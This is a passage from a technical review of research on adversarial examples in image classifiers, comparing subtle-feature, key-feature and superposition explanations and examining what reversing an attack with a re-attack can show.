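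### Adversarial examples that teach a network nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attack need not use subtle features. An ordinary attack that turns a dog into a plane may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky, and another network could learn from that. Nakkiran wanted perturbations without this kind of information. He trained ten more networks f₁, …, f₁₀ of the same design as the attacked network f, then moved each image in the direction

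$$-\Big(\nabla_x J_f(x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \nabla_x J_{f_i}(x, y)\Big)$$

where the subscript on J shows which network's loss it is. The first term pushes f towards the wrong label t, and the second keeps the other ten networks on the correct label y. The attack still fooled f on at least 98.6% of images. Nakkiran then tested whether the examples fooled a freshly trained network that had played no part in making them, and repeated the fixed-relabelling experiment with them on CIFAR-10.

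| Attack | Fools a new network | After retraining, correct label | After retraining, label suggested by visible features |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ limit | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L∞ limit | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 limit | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 limit | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's examples hardly transferred, and the new network learned nothing about the correct classes from them. Its accuracy was below the 10% expected from guessing because it had learned the shifted labels so well. He calls such examples "bugs", since they exploit quirks of one trained network instead of patterns in the data.

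Nakkiran also built a dataset that he argues has no subtle features by any reasonable definition. Its images are all black or all white, with a little random noise in each pixel and the wrong label on 10% of the images. Pixel values run from about −1 to +1, and a simple linear classifier can resist changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so the weakness probably came from memorising the mislabelled images.

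Engstrom and colleagues accept both demonstrations. They say they claimed that many adversarial examples, not all, come from useful features, and they conclude that fixing bugs will not remove the problem. They also say Nakkiran's examples strengthen the link between transfer and learning, because other networks were not fooled by his images and did not learn from them either. When they added his dataset to their plot of learning against transfer, it fell on the existing trend line.

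The reply is convincing on its main point, but one part depends on the experimental settings. Engstrom and colleagues stress that their retrained network followed the perturbations more than the visible features, by 43.7% to 16.2%. In Nakkiran's runs with ordinary PGD, the gap was much smaller under the L2 limit, and under the L∞ limit the network followed the visible features more. The networks still learned something from the perturbations in both runs, since their accuracy was at least twice chance. But the experiment doesn't establish that networks generally rely more on subtle features than on visible ones.

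Nakkiran also considers the formal definition vacuous because, he says, every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the real data. Adding a fragile, useless pattern to a robust feature produces one such counterpart. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition would count this combination as a useful, non-robust feature. But an attack would flip only the useless part, so a network trained with fixed relabelling would learn the wrong classes from the robust part. Their retrained networks learned the correct classes, so the experiment is better evidence than the definition alone would suggest.

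### How many attacks use subtle features

Both kinds of adversarial example exist, so it matters how common each one is. In January 2026, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* proposed a way to tell them apart, based on whether an attack on one network also affects others. The researchers trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and averaged their outputs. For an original image x with label y and an adversarial version x′ with label t, they calculated

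$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x')\big)}{d_{y,t}}$$

f̃ is the average output of the four copies, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The denominator is the average distance between the copies' outputs for a clean image of class y and a clean image of class t. A score of 1 means the copies' outputs for x and x′ differ as much as their outputs for clean images of the two classes do on average. A score near 0 means the attack barely changed the copies' outputs, so it probably exploited a bug in one network.

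The table gives the percentage of successful targeted PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10. The third column is for networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights that keep the loss low even when the weights change slightly.

| L∞ limit | Ordinary training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
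| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

On ordinary networks, most successful attacks were bugs at the smallest perturbation size, but almost none were at 8/255, a common limit in robustness research. A bug often takes a smaller perturbation than flipping a shared feature does. But when the attack can use a larger perturbation, the gradient mostly leads it to shared features.

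This matters for the reversal experiments, which often used very small perturbations. In the BIM examples that Morimoto and colleagues reversed on CIFAR-10, the perturbations had an average L2 length of 0.270, or roughly 1.2/255 per value if spread evenly. Bugs are common in that range, but the percentages may not carry over because those attacks were untargeted and used a different network.

The researchers also tested how often each kind of example kept its wrong label after the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes they had used in training. The model still gave ordinary PGD examples the target label 95.1% of the time and the original label only 4.5% of the time. It gave examples made by Nakkiran's method their original label 85.7% of the time, so bugs can be very easy to reverse, even without a gradient.

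SAM made bugs rarer but did not make the shared features harder to manipulate. An attack that changed those features needed an average L2 length of 0.38 with or without SAM, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. This supports treating bugs and manipulable shared features as separate weaknesses, though the researchers expect real examples to fall on a spectrum between them.

The main limitation of the score is that all five networks have the same architecture and training data, so a blind spot they all share would look like a feature of the data. The researchers therefore tested whether low-scoring examples could teach a new network. Their versions of the relabelling experiment gave 62.0% for random relabelling and 33.4% for fixed relabelling with ordinary PGD, but only 11.3% and 7.8% with Nakkiran's method.

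### Medical images and unaltered photographs

Subtle features also turn up outside everyday photographs. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the random-relabelling experiment on five sets of small medical images, with perturbations of at most 4/255 per pixel value. The retrained networks did better than chance on all five. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, balanced accuracy was 59.24%, compared with about 11% for guessing. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays, it was 81.62%, compared with 50%. (Balanced accuracy gives every class equal weight.)

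They used only random relabelling, so some of this accuracy could have come from robust features, as in the experiment that reached 25.2% on CIFAR-10. But they have separate evidence that subtle features matter. Adversarial training, which discourages a network from using these features, lowered balanced accuracy from 88.55% to 76.08% on PathMNIST and from 82.90% to 72.60% on OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans.

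The ranking reversed when Mouton and colleagues corrupted the test images with changes such as blur, noise and compression. The ordinary network scored 24.89% on PathMNIST and the adversarially trained one scored 45.78%. On OctMNIST the scores were 27.72% and 60.90%. Subtle features seem to be real but reliable only when new images closely resemble the training images. The study tested one type of convolutional network on 32-by-32-pixel images with artificial corruptions, so it can't show how large the effect would be in a hospital.

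Subtle features may also cause mistakes on images nobody has attacked. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang et al., October 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. Only the ordinary network was right on 5,002 images, as one would expect if subtle features usually help, but only the adversarially trained network was right on another 2,140 (4.28%). The paper calls the 2,140 images "jammed" and argues that fine-grained patterns in them mislead the ordinary network.

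Filtering out fine detail from the jammed images raised the ordinary network's accuracy on them from zero to 31.8%. The same filter reduced its accuracy to 85.1% on images that both networks had originally labelled correctly. Moving the fine detail of jammed images onto other photographs gave those photographs the jammed image's wrong label only 0.17% of the time, so the fine detail seems to mislead the network only when combined with the rest of the image it came from.

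This evidence is weaker than the relabelling experiment because Zhang and colleagues define jammed images by a disagreement between two networks, and any two imperfect networks disagree on some images. The ordinary network also starts with no correct answers on this set, so almost any change to the images could only raise its accuracy. Cropping 2% from the images removed 738 of the 2,140 images in the jammed set and added 873 others, which suggests that at least one of the networks was close to changing its answer on many of them. A useful comparison would replace the adversarially trained network with a second ordinary one and measure how often filtering restores the correct label when neither network avoids subtle features.

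The failure to move patterns between photographs suggests that a subtle feature may not be a fixed pattern that one can paste onto any picture. This failure doesn't contradict Ilyas and colleagues, because their attack computes a new perturbation for each image.

### Are these features useful outside supervised learning?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* accepts that subtle features help supervised classifiers, which learn from labelled images, but disputes that this makes the features useful in general. It argues that a feature that captures something real about cats should also help networks that learn in other ways. The researchers tested three methods that learn without labels: contrastive learning, which matches altered copies of the same image; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion models, which remove added noise.

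They used another procedure from Ilyas and colleagues instead of the relabelled adversarial examples. It starts with an unrelated image and changes it until a network's late-layer activations match those for a chosen training image. The altered image then gets the chosen image's label. With an ordinary network, this produces a "non-robust" dataset whose pictures still look much like the starting images. With an adversarially trained network, it produces a "robust" dataset with visible features of the labelled class.

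The researchers trained networks on each dataset with all four methods, then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned. They divided its test accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with normal images, and took the lowest ratio across the methods. On CIFAR-10 this ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained with different methods, even when they shared an architecture.

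These results show that much of what an attack exploits depends on how the network learned, but they are weaker evidence that the features aren't real. Training a network to fill in missing patches does little to make it preserve faint patterns, because the visible picture accounts for most of the pixels. The network could therefore lose a pattern that predicts the label very well. The paper compares non-robust features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that someone has planted in the training data to trigger a certain label. But a planted pattern wouldn't help a network classify ordinary test images, whereas the patterns in the relabelling experiment did. The disagreement is partly about what "useful" should mean, and the narrower meaning that Ilyas and colleagues use is the relevant one for reversing an attack on a supervised classifier.

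The paper also challenges the claim that training on robust features alone makes a network robust. Networks trained on the robust dataset did badly against AutoAttack, which the researchers took as a sign that the data are not the only source of vulnerability. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* found a similar weakness but explained it differently. Under attacks of 8/255, a network trained on the robust dataset kept only 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. Only 9.6% of the successful attacks scored below 0.10, so most were not bugs, and the robust dataset had probably not removed the subtle features.

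### What this account predicts for a reverse step

An attack that works through subtle features weakens the faint patterns of the original class and strengthens those of the wrong one. A re-attack should do the opposite. In the example with two measurements, the attack left the score at −3.2, and raising both measurements by 0.08 makes it positive again. About 98% of the recovery comes from the faint measurement. With more than two classes, this should hold mainly when the original class is the runner-up.

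The re-attack should also transfer between networks. If an adversarial panda made on one network also fools a second, a re-attack computed on the first should move the second network's output back towards "panda" more often than a random step of the same length would. For a bug of the kind Nakkiran made, the re-attack should correct the first network but have little effect on the second, which was never fooled.

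Finally, a new network should be able to learn from the reverse steps. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* describes non-robust features as resembling the adversarial perturbations of ordinary networks, which suggests adding the reverse steps to pictures of other classes, labelling those pictures "panda" and training the network on them. If the network then recognised real pandas, the steps must have contained patterns of that class. A failure would be harder to interpret, since a perturbation made for one picture may not work on another. Training on the restored images with their original labels would prove nothing, because the network could learn from the visible panda instead.

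The steps would also have to be much longer than in most reversal experiments. On CIFAR-10, the BIM re-attacks on BIM examples had an average L2 length of 0.0008, about 600 times shorter than the limit of 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used. A fair test would start with attacks that go well past the boundary and continue each re-attack after the label returns.

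## The case that attacks work by disrupting key features

People label photographs by what they can see in them, such as the shape of a frog. A network that learns from those labels should rely at least partly on the same visible features, so an attack that changes its answer has probably altered some of them. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, by Menn, Feng and colleagues, starts from this argument. Most perturbations look like noise, but Menn and colleagues suggest two reasons why they might still contain visible features: gradients are noisy, and each network has learned only some of the features that identify a frog, so its perturbation contains only fragments of a frog.

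### An inverted outline

If the noise differs between networks but the fragments belong to the same frog, averaging many perturbations of one photograph should cancel the noise and assemble the fragments. Menn and colleagues collected 270 ImageNet networks with a wide range of architectures. For each network they made ten copies of the photograph with slightly different random noise, attacked every copy, and averaged the 2,700 perturbations:

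$$\bar{\delta} = \frac{1}{2700}\sum_{k=1}^{270}\,\sum_{r=1}^{10} \delta_k(x + u_{kr})$$

Here δ_k is the perturbation from attacking network k, and u_kr is the random noise in copy r of that network. The experiment used 200 photographs from 20 classes and untargeted BIM, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool attacks.

The averaged perturbations showed the object's outline with its sign inverted, so adding one to the photograph lowers the object's contrast, which is the masking effect. One example used a DenseNet-121 network that wasn't among the 270. It labelled a photograph "tree frog" with 87.5% confidence, but labelled it "African chameleon" with 81.0% confidence after the averaged perturbation was added.

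To test how recognisable the outlines were, Menn and colleagues flipped the sign back, rescaled each perturbation to the brightness and contrast of an ordinary photograph, and asked people to choose among the 20 classes. People named the right class for 80.7% of the averaged BIM perturbations, compared with 5% for guessing. VGG-16, another network outside the 270, classified 56.0% of them correctly, but only 5.5% of the BIM perturbations made with a single ResNet-50, which is about chance.

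Menn and colleagues also ruled out some ways the outline could have been an artefact. A pixel that is already as bright as possible can only get darker, so clipping pixel values to their normal range makes a perturbation look like an inverted copy of the photograph. They therefore didn't clip them. The outline still appeared, though less clearly, when they left out the random noise. It also appeared with two attacks that don't use gradients.

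They then tested whether the part of the perturbation on the object causes most of the drop in accuracy. Using hand-drawn object boundaries, they split each averaged perturbation into an object part and a background part, and changed every pixel value in one part by 0.02. Perturbing only the object lowered the test networks' average accuracy from 81.8% to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack. Perturbing only the background lowered it to between 60.6% and 69.0%, even though the background covered slightly more of the image. In a version without the random noise, raising the change to 0.1 per value lowered accuracy to 11.3% when only the object was perturbed, but accuracy never fell below 61.4% when only the background was.

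The object clearly matters more than its surroundings. But a frog's subtle features, such as the fine texture of its skin, are presumably on the frog too, so this test can't separate their effect from that of its outline.

### What averaging leaves out

Averaging across many networks may keep what they share while losing what fools each individual network. The accuracy figures in the table below support this concern. Menn and colleagues scaled every perturbation to change each pixel value by 0.02. The single-network perturbations came from the same ResNet-50 as in the second column. The last column gives the average accuracy of BN-Inception, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16.

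| Added to the photograph | ResNet-50 accuracy | Average accuracy of three other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.0% | 81.3% |
| Random noise | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| BIM, single network | 0.0% | 63.3% |
| BIM, averaged | 13.0% | 13.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner, single network | 7.0% | 77.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner, averaged | 18.5% | 19.7% |
| DeepFool, single network | 4.5% | 68.3% |
| DeepFool, averaged | 14.0% | 15.2% |

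The noise-like perturbations made for ResNet-50 worked better against it than the averaged ones with the visible outline, so an attack on one network doesn't need a recognisable outline. The averaged perturbations were far stronger against the other networks, which suggests that the outline has more to do with why attacks transfer.

Averaging perturbations across networks can greatly increase the relative size of a pattern they share. In a simple model, each network's perturbation is the sum of a shared pattern and a private one, and the private patterns are unrelated to one another. If the shared pattern makes up 2% of each perturbation's squared length, it makes up about 85% of the average's squared length when 270 networks are used. The outline could therefore dominate the average while being a small part of every attack. It might still be important, because a pattern's length doesn't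 determine its effect on the label.

Averaging across networks may also exaggerate masking relative to generation. An untargeted attack lowers the true class's logit on every network, but the class that replaces it can be a chameleon for one network and a lizard for another, so these contributions partly cancel in the average. An untargeted attack on a single network could therefore add another class's traits about as much as it masks the original's. Some MNIST results suggest this. The averaged perturbation for a handwritten 1 contained a blurred 4 under BIM and a clear 7 under Carlini–Wagner, although both attacks were untargeted.

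The lost contrast is also probably too small to change the label. Suppose a frog is brighter than the leaves around it by 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Darkening the frog by 0.02 and brightening the leaves by 0.02 reduces the difference to 0.36, a drop of 10%. Photographs of frogs surely vary in contrast by more than that, so a network that relied only on the frog's overall shape should rarely be fooled. The perturbation probably also alters finer patterns in the photograph, which a change of 0.02 can erase or reverse. One could check this by separating the averaged perturbation into coarse and fine detail and adding each to the photograph on its own.

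Some evidence suggests that shared perturbations also affect people. Menn and colleagues cite an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues (2018), who made targeted perturbations using several networks at once, each with an added layer that imitates the retina. When people saw the altered images for only 60 to 70 milliseconds, their accuracy dropped by about 10%. However, Elsayed and colleagues designed their perturbations to work on many networks, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary attack on a single network affects people.

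Menn and colleagues say that their findings don't rule out other causes. They provide good evidence that networks share some sensitivity to visible features and that attacks can exploit it, but much weaker evidence about how much of a typical attack works this way.

### Adding another class's traits

The generation effect is clearest when the target resembles the original class. Menn and colleagues turned a Siamese cat into a "tiger" with a targeted Carlini–Wagner attack. In the averaged version, the cat's fur turned more orange, its stripes became more pronounced, and its eyes changed from blue to orange. When they turned a hen into a "cock", its crest became larger and redder and its feathers became brighter.

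The researchers deliberately chose similar classes. A car can be made to look slightly more like a snake in many ways, and these differ between networks, so the traits tend to cancel when averaged. Making a hen look like a cock, by contrast, mostly means adding a crest. The published evidence for the generation effect on ImageNet therefore consists mainly of examples from favourable pairs, and it lacks the kind of recognition test that supports the masking effect.

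Menn and colleagues also use these traits to reinterpret the relabelling experiment, in which a network learned real classes from perturbed images with seemingly wrong labels. As a partial explanation, they propose that each perturbation contained recognisable features of the class given by the image's new label, and that the network learned from those features. A single perturbation may look like noise, but training on tens of thousands of them could bring out what they have in common, much as averaging does.

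This reading conflicts less with the subtle-feature account than it seems. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature non-robust if a small perturbation can flip it, whether or not a person could recognise it after enough averaging. A faint trace of orange fur could be both non-robust and recognisable after averaging. The remaining disagreement is whether the network learned mostly from traces like this or from patterns that would mean nothing to a person, and the relabelling experiment doesn't show which.

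### Raising one class and lowering another

Averaging isn't the only way to look for masking and generation. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, measured how much each part of a single attack lowers the true class and how much it raises the target. They divided ImageNet images into small squares and removed the perturbation from one square at a time. If this raised the true class's logit by d₀ and lowered the target's by d_t, they scored the square as

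$$r = \log_2 \frac{d_t}{d_0}$$

A score below −1 means the perturbation in that square suppresses the true class more than twice as strongly as it promotes the target. A score above 1 means the reverse, and anything in between counts as balanced.

Xu and colleagues compared these squares with class activation maps, which highlight the regions of an image that contribute most to a class. In a photograph of a Japanese spaniel, altered so that the network labelled it "bullfrog", suppression was concentrated on the dog's face and promotion in the region that the network now treated as the bullfrog's face. When the important regions for two classes overlapped, a perturbation there could suppress one class and promote the other.

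Suppression alone was an inefficient way to reach a chosen target class. Xu and colleagues confined an attack to the image region that mattered most for the true class. In their example, which changed the classification of a flatworm to "knot", this raised the largest local distortion from 0.25 to 1.2. The unrestricted attack had been promoting "knot" elsewhere in the image. This counts against disruption as a full explanation of targeted attacks, though untargeted attacks might need less promotion because any wrong class will do.

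Xu and colleagues also matched hidden units in a ResNet-152 network to concepts. A unit matches "lamp", for example, if the parts of images that activate it overlap with the parts that people have marked as lamps. Untargeted PGD attacks most affected units that matched such concepts better than randomly chosen units did, especially in the deep layers. When they attacked photographs of table lamps so that the network labelled them "couch", a deep lamp unit responded less and a sofa unit responded more. An attack from "airliner" to "seashore" similarly weakened the response of an airplane unit and strengthened that of a beach unit. A shallow unit for the colour blue responded to both versions, probably because sky and sea are both blue.

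Linear probes give similar evidence. A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects one concept from a network's internal activations. In a preliminary experiment on a fruit and vegetable classifier built on CLIP, an iterated FGSM attack turned a lemon into a "tomato". In the last layer, the output of the "ovaloid" probe fell during the attack and the output of the "sphere" probe rose. The "sphere" probe's output didn't change in the first or middle layers. An attack from "lemon" to "banana" left the "yellow" probe's output unchanged. These results are for individual images, and each probe may not have measured the concept it was named after. The "sphere" probe also worked less well in early layers, so it might have missed a change there.

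Experiments like these show that attacks suppress one class's concepts and promote another's in deep layers, but they do not show which kind of pattern in the image causes the change. The last layers decide the label, so any successful attack has to change something there, whatever it did to the pixels. A faint pattern that no person would notice could activate a sofa unit just as well as something shaped like a sofa. A weaker lamp unit also does not mean that the network has lost all information about the lamp, since the feature inversion results show that much of the clean image can survive in deep layers after an attack.

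### When features share directions

A newer explanation starts from how networks store features. Here a feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, and the layer represents an image as a sum of such directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. If there are more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be perpendicular. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. For directions v_i of length 1 and strengths a_i, reading feature j from the activations h gives

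$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The contributions of the other features add up to interference. Most features are absent from any one natural image, so the interference is usually small, and the network can learn to ignore it. An attacker can make it large by slightly changing many features at once.

Suppose feature j overlaps with 100 others, each by 0.1, and an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.02. Changing only feature j raises its reading by 0.02. Changing all 101 features raises it by 0.22, or 11 times as much, although no single feature has changed noticeably. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same accumulation across pixels, but here it happens across features inside the network.

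Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in a toy network trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was present, because rarer features interfere less often and the network packs in more of them. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable to attack, with a correlation of about 0.99 for one type of attack. An exception occurred when the network arranged features in opposite pairs, which temporarily made it more robust. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and in one comparison a normally trained network had about twice as much interference as an adversarially trained one.

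The evidence from real networks is less direct. Nobody can yet count the true features of a ResNet-18, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of learned features with only a few active at once. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They couldn't think of another explanation, but a robust network's activations might be easier to reconstruct because they vary in fewer ways.

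PGD attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351, while FGSM raised it only to 128. One would expect the rise under PGD if attacks work by making small changes to many features. But an autoencoder could also activate more features because attacked images differ from its training images.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a toy classification task in which the correct answer is always known. Each input lists the evidence for k classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence in total. The network has to squeeze this list through a layer with only m dimensions, where m is smaller than k. If W_e is the matrix that does the squeezing and w_c is the direction from which the network reads class c, the most efficient perturbation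 for turning class s into class t is

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$$

PGD perturbations closely matched this prediction, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. This is not very surprising, because the network is linear and the formula is the gradient of the difference between two logits. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that the formula alone doesn't establish that superposition causes the vulnerability.

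The comparison with a wider layer is better evidence. When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as there were classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Any change large enough to alter the network's answer had also altered the correct answer. In another test, where they forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class.

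The toy task also suggests why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starting points arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When Stevinson and colleagues changed the inputs so that evidence for certain classes tended to occur together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. The same mechanism can therefore produce either a bug specific to one network or a weakness that many networks share.

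They then inserted narrow layers into vision transformers, a type of image classifier, and trained these on photographs. In one CIFAR-10 example, an attack that turned a truck into a "car" also suppressed "horse" and amplified "ship". The overlaps between class directions predicted such side effects well when the narrow layer had two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89), but poorly when it had ten, one for each class (0.16). Some of the high correlation probably comes from the set-up, since an attack has few ways to move in two dimensions. The two-dimensional networks were also poor classifiers, with 58.7% accuracy compared with 89.3%.

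Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. Gorton and Lewis go further and suggest that it might be the main cause. Shi and colleagues consider the question unresolved for general deep networks. They cite Bereska and colleagues (2025), who estimated the number of features differently and found that it can rise as a network becomes more robust.

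Superposition doesn't clearly support either side of the debate over whether attacks exploit subtle features or disrupt key ones. In the toy classification task, the original class still has the most evidence after a successful attack, so the attack hasn't removed the key feature. Much of the perturbation changes the evidence for classes other than the original and the target. When inputs are independent, that evidence doesn't help to decide which of those two classes has more evidence, so it isn't a useful subtle feature of the target either. The attack works because of how the network stores its features, and Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one arrangement and fragile in another.

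*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects superposition to subtle features. It uses the same kind of toy network as Gorton and Lewis, but with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones that stand in for non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested. At two of those levels, a normally trained network kept all 100 features. On this account, adversarial training reduces superposition because it leaves the network with fewer features to store.

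The settings made this result likely. Strong features had values of up to 6, weak ones never exceeded 0.2, and the attack's size was roughly 1, a tenth of the average input length. The attack could therefore be about five times the maximum value of a weak feature. In addition, the network's task was to reconstruct its input without labels, so the weak features were not useful for classification in the sense that Ilyas and colleagues meant. The experiment shows that the two accounts can be compatible, but it doesn't show that they describe the same features in an image classifier.

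### What a reverse step should restore

If an untargeted attack works by masking, a re-attack should raise the object's contrast again. After a targeted attack, the re-attack should also remove some of the traits the attack added, such as the orange in the cat's fur. One could test this by attacking the same photograph on many networks, re-attacking each adversarial example, and averaging the re-attacks. People should then recognise the original object in the average without flipping its sign. The same caution about averaging would apply, so it would also be worth checking how well each network's re-attack matches the average.

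The part of the re-attack on the object should restore more labels than a part of equal length on the background. But that would also happen if the re-attack mainly restored subtle features of the object. A more informative test would increase the object's contrast with its surroundings without using the gradient, through a change of the same length as the re-attack. If lost contrast caused the error, this change should restore the label more often than random noise of that length. If only the gradient step works, the network is probably responding to finer patterns.

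These tests, like those of the subtle-feature account, need adversarial examples well past the decision boundary. Morimoto and colleagues' tiny BIM re-attacks on CIFAR-10 recovered the correct label without restoring any visible contrast.

Under superposition, by contrast, a re-attack should undo the interference along with the change to the two main classes. After the attack that turned a truck into a "car", the re-attack should raise the "horse" logit and lower the "ship" logit. An experimenter could compare these side effects with the overlaps between class directions, which can be computed directly from the network's last-layer weights.

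## What a successful reversal can and cannot show about features

Suppose a re-attack changes the label of an altered photograph from "gibbon" back to "panda". Someone who favours the key-feature explanation could argue that the original attack must have suppressed the features by which the classifier recognises pandas, because it lowered the classifier's evidence for "panda" and the re-attack restored it. Someone who favours subtle features could argue from the same result that the classifier must rely on patterns people don't notice, because a change too faint for a person to see was enough to switch the label.

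No published study appears to have used a re-attack to test one explanation against the other. Mao and colleagues conclude from their repairs that networks are vulnerable "partly because their representations do not enforce the natural structure of images". But natural structure includes both outlines and fine texture, so this conclusion doesn't favour either explanation. Morimoto and colleagues suggest that re-attacks might help characterise adversarial examples, but say this needs more investigation.

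*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* comes closest. It suggests that checking whether the wrong label survives the random crops, flips and colour changes used in training could distinguish bugs from examples that use features of the data. This test infers the mechanism behind an example from whether the correct label is restored, but it uses random changes instead of a gradient step and doesn't distinguish subtle features from key ones.

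### Where the two arguments go wrong

The label depends only on which logit is highest, so the original class can return even if the attack never suppressed its features. Suppose the logits are 5 for panda and 3 for gibbon, and an attack raises gibbon to 5.2 while panda stays at 5. A re-attack that lowers gibbon to 4.9 restores the label "panda" without changing the evidence for a panda.

Some real attacks may leave much of the evidence for the original class intact. When Xu and colleagues examined an attack that turned a badger into a "computer", they found that most parts of the perturbation mainly raised the logit for "computer". *FDA* (2019), which introduced the Feature Disruptive Attack, reports that ordinary attacks tend either to change the prediction to a similar class or to leave the original label with a comparatively high probability.

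Steps against the gradient also correct mistakes on clean images, where there is no attack to undo. *The Role of Sign and Direction of Gradient* (Agarwal, 2020) reports that such steps reduced AlexNet's error rate on CIFAR-10 from 36.46% to 4.29%.

The argument for subtle features starts from a sounder premise, which is that something in the decision must be fragile if an invisible change flips the label. The original attack already showed this fragility, so reversing the attack adds little evidence for it.

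The argument also does not account for close competition between classes. Suppose a frog's outline contributes 9.0 to the logit for "frog" and 8.6 to the logit for "chameleon", and its fine texture adds another 0.3 to "frog". An attack that lowers the texture's contribution by 0.8 puts "chameleon" ahead by 0.1, and a faint reverse step puts "frog" back in front. The texture decided between the two labels, but the outline provided almost all the evidence for "frog" and ruled out the other 998 classes. Whether the decision "rests on" subtle patterns therefore depends on whether one means the choice between these two labels or the elimination of the rest.

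### Two toy classifiers

Reversal can't distinguish the two explanations, even without a third class or a curved boundary. Consider two classifiers that label a picture "frog" when their score is positive. The outline classifier's score is 10 times the contrast, which is how much brighter the frog's outline is than a plain background. The pixel classifier's score is the sum of 1,000 values from pixels scattered over the picture, each multiplied by 0.01. Each value is the pixel's distance from mid-grey, positive if it favours "frog". In the original picture, the contrast is 0.05, and so is each of the 1,000 values.

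| | Outline classifier | Pixel classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 | 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.5 |
| After an attack of 0.06 | 10 × (−0.01) = −0.1 | 1,000 × 0.01 × (−0.01) = −0.1 |
| After a reverse step of 0.011 | 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 | 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.01 |

Both classifiers lose the correct label under the same attack and regain it after the same reverse step of just over 0.01. The same would be true for an attack of any size. If the outline has 1,000 pixels, 10 times their average contrast equals the sum of their contrasts, each multiplied by 0.01, so the classifiers use the same formula on different pixels. A person would see a faint frog in one arrangement and only grain in the other, but the reversal rate, the length of the re-attack and its cosine with −δ are identical.

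The outline in this example is unusually faint. If its contrast were 0.4 and the classifier multiplied it by 1.25, the original score would still be 0.5, but an attack of 0.06 would lower it only to 0.425. A classifier that relied entirely on a bold outline would therefore resist small attacks. The key-feature explanation can account for a small attack only if the feature is prominent to a person but gives the classifier a narrow margin.

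### How much of the perturbation remains

A restored label might at least seem to show that the re-attack had undone the perturbation. One can check this by calculating the share of δ that the re-attack δ′ cancels:

$$q = \frac{\lVert \delta' \rVert_2}{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}\,\cos(\delta', -\delta)$$

If the re-attack exactly reverses the original perturbation, q is 1. If the two are perpendicular, q is 0.

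For BIM re-attacks on BIM examples from CIFAR-10, the average lengths and cosine that Morimoto and colleagues report give q ≈ 0.0025, so about 99.75% of the perturbation remained when the correct label returned. The same calculation gives q below 0.08 for all 63 combinations of dataset, attack and re-attack in their experiments. These figures combine averages over 1,000 images, so q could be higher for some individual images.

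The conclusion doesn't depend much on the cosines. In 17 of the 21 combinations that re-attacked with BIM, the re-attack was on average less than 1% as long as the attack δ. Adding a vector that short can't shorten δ by more than 1%, whatever its direction.

Suppose an attack of 0.0501 on the outline classifier lowers the contrast from 0.05 to −0.0001, and a reverse step of 0.0002 raises it to 0.0001. The label is "frog" again, but the picture has only 0.2% of its original contrast. If the attack worked by masking the outline, the outline is still masked. Likewise, after a similar reversal with the pixel classifier, the faint pattern is still almost entirely missing.

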